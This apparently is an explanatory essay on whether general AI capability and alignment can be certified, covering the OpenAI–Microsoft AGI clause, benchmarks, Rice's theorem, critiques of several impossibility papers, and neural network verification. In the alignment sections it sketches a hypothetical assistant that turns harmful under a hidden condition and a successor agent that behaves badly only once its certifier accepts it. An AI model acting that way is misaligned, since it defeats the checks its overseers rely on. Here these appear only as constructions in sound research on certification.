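# Certifying General AI Capability: The Limits of Formal Proofs, Benchmarks and Human Checking

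## What it would take to certify general capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do a broad range of intellectual work about as well as people can, including work its makers did not prepare it for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. For a long time it named a research ambition. More recently, companies have written it into contracts, which need some way to determine whether AGI has been achieved. Can anyone establish that an AI system is generally capable, and what evidence would be enough?

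In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, which then held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, agreed on a procedure for verifying that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under their earlier terms, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel" (Microsoft, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

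Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel, what evidence they would examine or what definition they would apply. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a very different definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, sets out both definitions and remarks that the charter's wording is too loose to base a contract on.

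The clause has almost certainly lapsed. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement, and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. Willison took this to be the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported it as gone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes more cautiously that the public documents leave open whether the panel keeps any function. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to an Axios report quoted in Tech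 Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. He also conceded at the briefing that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

If OpenAI had made its declaration while the clause was in force, the panel would have had to define what it was verifying in more exact terms than "intelligence".

### Terms

A *capability* is what a system can do on a stated kind of task, under stated limits of time, computing and tools. "Can find and repair a fault in a 10,000-line program within an hour, with internet access" describes a capability, but "is good at coding" is too vague to be one. The definition includes the limits because they change the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it with a setup that let the model keep its reasoning between moves,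 and 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, which discards that reasoning after every move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

*General capability* is capability across a broad range of tasks, including ones the system was not prepared for. A system that can draft contracts, repair software and learn a newly invented card game has more of it than the strongest chess engine. There is no agreement on how broad the range must be. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, grades systems by how many task domains they master, and one of its higher grades requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent on that measure.

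The same AI systems can qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or the speed of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact results deserve less weight than the finding that they differ by definition.

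An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot gives one reply. For example, an agent reconciling a month's invoices opens the files, searches email for missing receipts, corrects the spreadsheet and checks the totals.

A *task distribution* is the range of tasks a claim covers and the weight given to each. A claim about customer support might cover refunds, late deliveries and complaints, weighted 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, such as 500 past refund requests worth one point each. Its *answer key* holds the reference answers or automatic tests used to mark answers, in this case the correct refund for each request. The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as right. A program can check a refund amount, but a manager would probably need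 to read a letter of apology.

A *certificate* is evidence for a stated claim that someone other than its maker can check. For example, 89 × 97 certifies that 8,633 is not prime, because anybody can do the multiplication. A certifier, the person or system that approves such claims, is *sound* if it never approves a false claim and *complete* if it approves every true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a driving examiner can be sound by failing everybody or complete by passing everybody. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a form of soundness, calling a system "safe" if it answers every question correctly or abstains. A safe system may therefore reply "don't know" whenever it is asked whether a program will ever stop running. Achieving both soundness and completeness is harder, and for some kinds of claims no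 algorithm can do it.

If the 2025 panel was unsound, it could have approved a false declaration and ended Microsoft's revenue share and research rights, while an incomplete panel could have rejected a true declaration and left OpenAI still paying that share.

### Formal proofs and proof assistants

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument that persuades other mathematicians. A formal proof spells out the argument in an exact symbolic language, as a list of statements that are each either an agreed starting assumption or follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, we can write them as 2j and 2k, where j and k are whole numbers, because "even" means "twice some whole number". Their sum, 2j + 2k, equals 2(j + k) by a law of arithmetic, so it is also twice a whole number. The argument covers infinitely many pairs,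 which no amount of testing could do. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software in which a person or an AI system writes the claim and the proof so that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the *kernel*, makes the final check.

When the claim concerns a program or a machine, the precise statement of the property to be proved is called the *specification*. The computer cannot check whether the specification captures what people wanted. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

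### What each kind of certificate asks people to trust

Someone who wanted to convince the panel could have offered a proof that, for every input of a certain kind, the system's output has a certain property. Such a proof would not depend on a lucky choice of test questions. The panel would still have to trust the kernel, the specification, and the match between the mathematical description and the machine that actually runs, with its tools and its rounded arithmetic. For general capability the specification is the main obstacle, since nobody has an agreed formula for doing intellectual work well. Majumdar (2026) attempts one in *The Relativity of AGI*, with nine conditions that include breadth (success on most tasks), adaptivity (competence after limited practice on a new task), transfer (earlier tasks help with later ones) and calibration (the system's stated confidence matches how often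 it succeeds). Each condition contains thresholds that somebody has to set.

*A score on sampled tasks* needs no theory of how the system works. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, propose a careful version. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and test each with private tasks that are new to the system and that an independent third party has audited. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, which shows where the system falls within the human range on each faculty. People who rely on the result must trust that the sampled tasks fairly represent the rest, that the answer key is right, that the grader applies it properly and that no answers leaked into training. They must also trust that a test of attention, for example, measures attention,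 which psychologists call construct validity. Burnell and colleagues think that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

*A judgement of the finished work* comes from people who examine what the system has produced, such as an engineer reviewing a software change or a referee reading a mathematical paper. This method can cover work that has no answer key, which is much of what professionals do. It depends on judges who know enough, have enough time and do not stand to gain from the verdict. The expert panel is mainly an example of this method, although the published terms did not bar its members from commissioning benchmarks. Its clearest merit was independence. By contrast, Aguilera Briones reads the public record as showing that under the 2019 terms OpenAI was to make the initial determination of AGI, even though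 its own obligations depended on the answer.

In practice, formal proofs and benchmarks both depend on some human judgement, because people write the answer keys for most benchmarks and decide whether a proof's specification means what it should.

### Three claims that evidence can support

The claim that an answer is right concerns one piece of work. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97, without knowing whether the factors came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess.

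The claim "this system is usually right on tasks like these" is about a system and a task distribution. Evidence for it might be a reliable record of how many of 1,000 randomly drawn four-digit numbers the system factorised correctly. That record does not establish that any single answer is correct, because a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is wrong once in twenty, and the percentage does not identify which answers those are.

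The claim that a system is generally capable covers tasks quite unlike factorising, including some that nobody has yet thought of. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era was such a claim, and the published evidence for it was of the "usually right" sort. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI reported 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests skill at attacking software. These are strong results on the tasks tested. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra's score there was no proof of AGI because the benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Tech Trenches also noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and its closest test of its charter definition. It granted that a high GDPval score would not have settled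 the matter either, since completing single tasks falls short of doing a job for months.

### The expected score

The claim that a system is usually right on tasks like these has a standard mathematical form:

G = E[performance on a task drawn from the distribution]

E is the expected value, the weighted average over all tasks. In Majumdar's fuller notation, the right-hand side is E[Π(τ, A; B)], where τ is a task drawn from the distribution μ, A is the system, Π is its performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and B is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines a benchmark score by the same expression and includes human interventions among the resources a budget can limit.

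An invented example shows how much the weights matter. One system does three kinds of work for two firms.

| Task | Performance | Weight at a support company | Weight at a law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 0.95 | 70% | 20% |
| Spreadsheets | 0.80 | 25% | 20% |
| Legal research | 0.40 | 5% | 60% |
| **G** | | **0.885** | **0.59** |

The system is identical in both columns. Majumdar proves that, in general, a system can meet every condition for AGI under one task distribution and fail under another, so the claim "this system is AGI" has no definite truth value unless it specifies a distribution. The proof puts all the weight on a single task that the system does well, then on a single task that it does badly. It therefore doesn't show how far G would move between two sensible distributions, which has to be measured.

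Majumdar rejects human ability as a fixed standard for general capability, arguing that people differ widely, that no canonical list of human tasks exists, and that human competence is itself fitted to a particular environment. Burnell and colleagues' protocol answers the first objection by naming a reference population, but they still choose the tasks themselves.

An average also does not show which tasks the system fails, so Majumdar defines a second measure, the highest score that the system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 90% and the system scores the same on every task within a row of the table, the measure is 0.80 for the support company and 0.40 for the law firm.

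OpenAI's charter definition also implies a distribution of tasks, in the phrase "most economically valuable work", but gives no weights. Counting work by hours, wages or number of occupations gives three different distributions, and a system might pass under one and fail under the others. Under the reported $100 billion test, customers would have chosen the tasks and marked the results by paying. Any certificate of general capability, whether it rests on a theorem, a benchmark or a panel, raises the questions of who chose the distribution and who marks the performance. The 2025 agreement assigned the marking to independent experts, but Microsoft's published summary includes nothing about the distribution.

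## Theorems on whether an algorithm can certify general intelligence

Suppose the parties to an AGI contract had agreed on a set of tasks, the weight of each and a way to mark performance. They might then want a program that takes the full description of any AI system and correctly determines whether the system is generally capable. Majumdar argues that nobody can write such a program. Other papers make similar arguments about alignment, which roughly means that a system behaves as people want it to. Most of these arguments depend on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which builds on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem.

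### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts. The checker's answer is therefore wrong when Contrary is run on its own text, so the checker cannot exist.

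Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to every *non-trivial* *semantic* property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's answers, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

Take the property "adds any two numbers correctly", and suppose that somebody had a checker for it. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, we could write a new program that works as follows:

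1. Receive two numbers to add.
2. Run M on w and ignore the result.
3. If M finishes, add the two numbers and print the sum.

The new program adds correctly if M halts on w and otherwise never prints anything, so the addition checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other semantic properties. Even if the new program took a million years to reach step 3, it would still count as adding correctly, because Rice's theorem places no limit on running time.

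The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also points out that the theorem concerns methods that work for every program, and does not rule out settling the question for a particular one. A certifier can also be sound without being complete. For example, a certifier for halting could approve only programs whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times. Every program it approved would halt, but it would also reject many programs that halt.

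### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to define general intelligence by a formula is that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a system A in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up the scores:

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e), summed over all environments e

V(A, e) is A's expected total reward in environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with K(e) = 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K(e) = 20 gets about one millionth. The formula has the same form as the expected score G, except that the weights depend on simplicity.

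Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute K. With a few hundred more bits, we could turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is over a million bits long. But this new program prints that string and is only about 10,000 bits long, which is a contradiction. We can still estimate K by running all short programs for a limited time. The estimate may be too high, though, and while it can fall as we allow more time, we can't generally tell when it has stopped falling.

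The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment takes 10 bits to describe in one language and 30 in another, its weight differs by a factor of about a million. Anyone using Legg and Hutter's formula therefore still chooses the task distribution by choosing the language.

### Majumdar's argument

The uncomputability of Υ is a fact about one definition, and a contract could use simpler weights. Majumdar's argument is meant to cover any weights. It concerns the statement

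AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

which is true if system A meets all nine of Majumdar's conditions on a family of tasks T, with weights μ, performance measure Π and budget B. The proof that the truth of this statement depends on μ, which compares two distributions of one task each, establishes the point only for breadth, because a single task need not satisfy conditions such as transfer. The gap is easy to repair. Start with a system that meets all nine conditions under some distribution, and then move all the weight to a task that it fails.

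The argument about certification has four steps:

1. Every system has a finite description, such as its code and weights. A certifier is a program that takes any such description and always answers yes or no.
2. Whether a system meets the nine conditions depends only on how it behaves on the tasks, so the property is semantic.
3. Some systems meet the conditions and others do not, so the property is non-trivial.
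4. By Rice's theorem, no certifier is both sound and complete.

A corollary extends the result to self-certification. If an AI system contained a procedure that gave the right verdict on every system, someone could extract it and use it as a certifier, which the theorem rules out. Majumdar concludes that plans for AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they depend on a system certifying its own general intelligence or that of its successors.

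### What the budget does to the proof

The fourth step is wrong. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar's certifier only has to judge systems that respect the budget B. The program in the proof of Rice's theorem is not such a system, since it begins by running M, which may never stop. If we cut M off at the limit, the program would respect the budget, but its behaviour would show only whether M stops within that limit, which we could find out by running M for that long.

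In simple cases, a sound and complete certifier exists. Suppose the family contains 1,000 simulated tasks with a limit of one hour each. The certifier runs the system on every task, stops each run after an hour, and uses the task weights to work out whether the system succeeds often enough. This takes at most 1,000 hours. The certifier then determines whether the system meets the conditions on transfer and tool use by running it again with and without practice or tools. A system that makes random choices can make only finitely many within its budget, so the certifier can in principle go through them all. Majumdar already assumes that a computer can simulate each system on each task.

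A certifier can assess a system's average performance over an infinite family of tasks if a computer can work out the tasks' weights. It runs enough tasks to cover 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Performance lies between 0 and 1, so the remaining tasks can add at most 0.001 to the average. If the pass mark is 0.8 and the tasks already run contribute 0.85, the system has passed. If the result is too close to the pass mark to decide, the certifier can run more tasks, and this could continue forever only if the average is exactly on the pass mark. Some other conditions might be harder to certify. Robustness, for example, requires the system to cope with every permitted change to its tasks, and there could be infinitely many of those.

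Such a certifier could require an impractical amount of resources, and many real tasks are hard to simulate. These are practical obstacles, whereas Majumdar claims a logical impossibility.

Fox had already raised a related objection in 2024 to *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021), which used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox calls any set of machines a *trait*. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same answers. Rice's theorem applies to non-trivial semantic traits, but not to a trait that includes a time limit, because adding idle loops to a machine can make it exceed the limit without changing its answers.

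Fox conjectures that intelligence is such a trait, giving the example of a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. People would probably think it less intelligent, however good its answers were. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem alone cannot show that intelligence is undecidable. Intelligence could still be undecidable, since some traits outside Rice's theorem are, and Fox leaves the question open until somebody defines intelligence more precisely. Majumdar's definition is precise enough for us to go further, because it states the budget.

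### Certifying oneself and one's successors

The corollary on self-certification depends on the theorem, so it fails too, but it would be weak even if the theorem held. It rules out only a system containing a procedure that correctly judges every system, and a system needs much less than that to judge itself. A procedure that always prints "yes" is right about any system that meets the conditions. This "yes" is worthless as evidence, but the theorem does not show that better evidence is impossible.

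A self-improving system doesn't need a complete certifier either. It could adopt only successors it can prove are better, though it would miss some good ones.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats successors more carefully. It considers a certifier that must decide whether a candidate is strictly better than a fixed existing agent. Its first theorem rules out such a certifier. The paper concedes that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but the proof also constructs, for any given certifier, a candidate that defeats it. The candidate runs the certifier on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A second theorem extends the result to a searcher that only has to find one improvement, not classify every candidate. Another theorem covers how to restore guarantees.

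The construction works only if the candidate can run the certifier, so it fails if, for example, the certifier takes a week and the candidate has an hour.

### Small shifts, robustness and samples

Majumdar has three further theorems that would make certificates fragile even where they exist. Each is stronger than its proof allows.

The first is that an "arbitrarily small" shift in the task distribution can make a generally intelligent system fail the definition. Majumdar measures the size of a shift by *total variation distance*, the largest change in the weight of any group of tasks. In the invented example of the support company and the law firm, legal research rises from 5 to 60 per cent of the work, so the distance is 55 percentage points.

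Suppose that a system fails on 1 per cent of tasks, by weight, and that the definition tolerates 5 per cent. Majumdar's proof mixes in extra weight η on a task that the system fails. The new failure rate is

0.01 × (1 − η) + η

which exceeds 0.05 only if η is greater than about 0.0404. No cleverer shift does much better, because a shift of total variation distance d can raise the failure rate by at most d, so d must exceed 4 points. Majumdar's theorem in fact includes the requirement that the shift be larger than the tolerated failure rate, and the words "arbitrarily small" then contradict it. They would be right only for a system that was already at the limit.

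A system with failure rate f under a tolerance δ is therefore guaranteed to still meet the breadth condition after any shift smaller than δ − f. A four-point margin gives little protection against a change of customers, but a certificate could state it.

According to the second theorem, robustness fails if some permitted change, such as rewording the questions, makes the system noticeably worse on any set of tasks with positive weight m. The share of unharmed tasks is then 1 − m. The proof relies on 1 − m being less than 1 and on 1 being no greater than 1 − δ, but the second inequality holds only if δ is zero. If rewording harms 1 per cent of tasks and the definition tolerates 5 per cent, the system passes, because 99 per cent of tasks are unharmed and only 95 per cent need to be. The correct condition for failure is that m exceeds δ.

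The third theorem concerns an evaluator who draws n tasks at random and watches everything the system does on them. Majumdar claims that for any sample size and any decision rule, there are two distributions of tasks, one where the system meets the definition and one where it doesn't, such that the rule's chances of being right on each add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss. In the proof, the system passes every task in the first distribution, while the second gives a little over 5 per cent of its weight to a task that the system fails. If that task isn't in the sample, the evaluator cannot tell the two distributions apart.

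But the task will probably come up. The chance that 100 random tasks all miss a region with 5 per cent of the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. An evaluator who approves the system only if it makes no mistakes in 100 tasks will always be right about the first distribution and right about the second at least 99.4 per cent of the time. The two probabilities add to about 1.99. The error is in the last line of the proof, where Majumdar writes an upper limit of 1, although the preceding inequalities give a limit of nearly 2 for this evaluator.

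A weaker version of the theorem is true. If the system fails on exactly 5 per cent of tasks under one distribution and on 5.001 per cent under the other, 100 tasks will almost never distinguish the two. Any measurement has this difficulty near a cut-off. An evaluator can deal with it by giving no verdict on close cases.

### Why alignment is harder to certify

Three papers use similar mathematics to study whether anyone can certify that a system is aligned, rather than capable: *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), and Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as any non-trivial set of functions that a program might compute, and for much of the paper treats a system as unsafe if it commits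 a single violation on any input. Majumdar's definition of AGI, by contrast, uses averages and tolerated failure rates.

Suppose an AI assistant responds to a message of n characters by first running some program M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the assistant gives a harmful reply, and otherwise it gives a helpful one. The assistant always replies within a limited time, but it is safe on all messages only if M never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every assistant of this kind, whether it will ever do harm, so a time limit alone does not make alignment decidable. Certifying that such an assistant is helpful on at least 99 per cent of messages is much easier. If 99.9 per cent of messages have fewer than 10,000 characters, we can run M for 10,000 steps and see whether it stops. If it doesn't, the assistant passes, even though it might still do harm on a longer message.

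*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* reduces checking any model for alignment to the halting problem, and proposes building only machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this solves only part of the problem. An exhaustive search can in principle decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but the search may be far too long, as it would be for chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations of hardware. Certifying one fixed system on known hardware does not require that broader guarantee, but Gumbau Mezquita demands it on the grounds that a system able to rewrite itself might end up in any configuration.

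Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification separately. If a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes some safe programs unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next step. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether the status survives is itself a semantic property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

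The conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which concerns all programs at once. Suppose a calculator adds new products to its multiplication table every day, always by a correct method. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof shows that it will never give a wrong product. The calculator isn't general, but it shows that change alone does not prevent certification. Gumbau Mezquita also defines a general system as one that can run any program and modify itself without limit. A frozen model that did every office job well might not be general in that sense, although it would be highly capable in the ordinary sense.

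### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal adds a third requirement to soundness and completeness. A certifier is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no certifier of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can have all three properties, but that each pair is possible:

| Properties kept | Example | What is lost |
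|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exhaustive solvers for small networks | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Sound and tractable | Methods that bound a network's outputs over a limited region | Nothing is certified outside the region |
| Complete and tractable | Approving every system that reaches a given score on a substitute measure | Some misaligned systems pass |

A certifier can be both sound and complete only for limited systems. If a system can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out such a certifier, however long the certifier runs. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly in that category, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to analyse a network.

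Agarwal's argument that a sound and tractable certifier must be incomplete is less convincing. A fast certifier can ask the system only a limited number of questions. Agarwal assumes that for any such set of questions, there are two systems that give the same answers, one aligned and the other not. The certifier must treat both alike, so it either approves the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one. This argument works if the certifier sees only answers, but Agarwal defines a certifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, which would let it read the code and weights.

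Agarwal's own example shows the weakness. A system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for any input above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside the narrow interval between them, so questions elsewhere cannot separate them. But a certifier could read θ, or ask about the input 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. To prove that some aligned systems must go uncertified, Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the questions are fixed. A real certifier would know the boundary beforehand. For large networks, reading the parameters reveals less, and the practical difficulty may well be as great as Agarwal believes.

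Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma from the difficulty of checking finite systems and the impossibility of checking all of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any certifier that inspects a limited set of inputs, and approves whatever behaves correctly on them, will approve some systems that misbehave on every other input. The proof constructs such a system from the list of inputs to be inspected. This construction would fail if the certifier drew its inputs at random and kept them secret until the test. The certifier would then almost certainly catch a system that misbehaved on most of the inputs it might meet, but would probably approve one that misbehaved on one input in a billion.

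### Whether a trusted system can be general

Panigrahy and Sharan study capability rather than certification. They show that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. A system is safe if it always either answers correctly or abstains, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof resembles Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. In the simplest version, A is a system that always gives a reply. A program G asks A whether G halts, then loops forever if A replies "yes" and halts otherwise. A "yes" would therefore be wrong, so a safe A never gives that reply, and G halts. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can follow this short proof. But A cannot correctly answer "yes", because that reply would make G loop forever, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

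Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also show that for any time limit of T steps, there is a program that people can prove, in a few lines, will not halt within T steps, but on which A must run for nearly T steps before it can safely say so. A similar limit holds even if safety only requires A's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the truth. Under that definition, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which a system that always finishes must abstain.

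The proofs are correct, but they have little bearing on general capability as most people understand it. The program G is built to defeat A, and a different system could give the right answer. Similar questions can defeat people. Alice cannot correctly answer "Will Alice answer no to this question?", although Bob can by watching her, and we would not conclude that Alice lacks general intelligence. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, failing on a single problem disqualifies a system, whereas such problems would normally have very little weight in an average over tasks. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system itself may become less far-fetched as such systems come into general use.

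### The need to state a distribution

Majumdar's result about distributions holds despite these objections. Suppose a contract requires an average score of 0.8. The invented system that scored 0.885 on the support company's work and 0.59 on the law firm's then passes at one firm and fails at the other. Without a stated distribution, the claim that it passes is neither true nor false. The exceptions are systems that pass every task or fail every task, because their result is the same under any distribution. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task, so requiring success under every distribution means requiring success on every task.

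Once somebody has stated the tasks, weights, performance measure and budget, a claim of general intelligence is true or false, and none of these theorems prevents an evaluator from finding out which, at least when the result is not too close to the pass mark. The claim can also cover a range of task distributions, such as all those within 4 percentage points of the original. OpenAI's charter does not give the weights, so the 2025 panel would have had to choose them before its verdict could be right or wrong.

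## What can be proved about a real neural network

Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, but an evaluator usually has one neural network, knows all its weights, and can try to prove something about that network alone. Researchers call this neural network verification, and they have held a yearly competition between their tools since 2020.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a score for each possible label. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and passes on the sum. In a *ReLU* network, a very common design, a neuron passes on zero instead if the sum is negative.

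### Bounds, layer by layer

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The most widely studied property is *local robustness*. For a photograph that the network labels correctly, this means the label must stay the same however the pixels change, as long as none changes by more than some small amount. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many pictures to check. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3^3072 possible pictures.

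Verifiers instead calculate limits on what each layer can produce. Here is a network with two neurons, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that the output y never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove the bound. The neuron h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The method misses this because it ignores that both depend on the same x₂. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a similar example in which the intervals are twice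 as wide as they should be.

A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. For any s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is at most s/2 + 1. Therefore h₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When we add these, x₂ cancels out, so y is at most x₁ + 2 and therefore at most 3, which is still not a tight enough bound.

The last resort is to split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active:

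- If both are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only h₁ is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only h₂ is active, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If neither is active, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the property. Bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since they sometimes give no verdict. Splitting makes the method complete, given enough time. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, combines bounds with splitting and works on thousands of cases in parallel.

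Loose bounds get much looser as networks get deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the straight-line bounds with intervals. The results hardly changed in a two-layer network, but the bounds moved by about 5 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. They were still sound, but bounds that loose are useless for proving that a label stays the same.

### Why verification is hard

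Two neurons give four cases, and 300 neurons can give 2^300. Good bounds eliminate most of the cases for many networks, but probably no method does so for all of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so a fast method that worked on every such network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

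The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In one kind of puzzle, the player must set yes/no variables so that every clause on a list is true, such as "a or b or not c". Write yes as 1 and no as 0. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and it needs only one neuron. A few more neurons can force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A network that adds up the results for 100 clauses can then output 100 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output always stays below 100 could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

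Agarwal relies on this result for networks that are too limited for Rice's theorem to cover. The result concerns the worst case, and the networks people train in practice may be easier.

### How far verification has got

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 and found a counterexample in the other 1,082.

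Most of the networks were small. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft had 13,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers) and five inputs, and the sentence classifier had about 4,000. Some image classifiers had a few million. The vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and labelled only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly.

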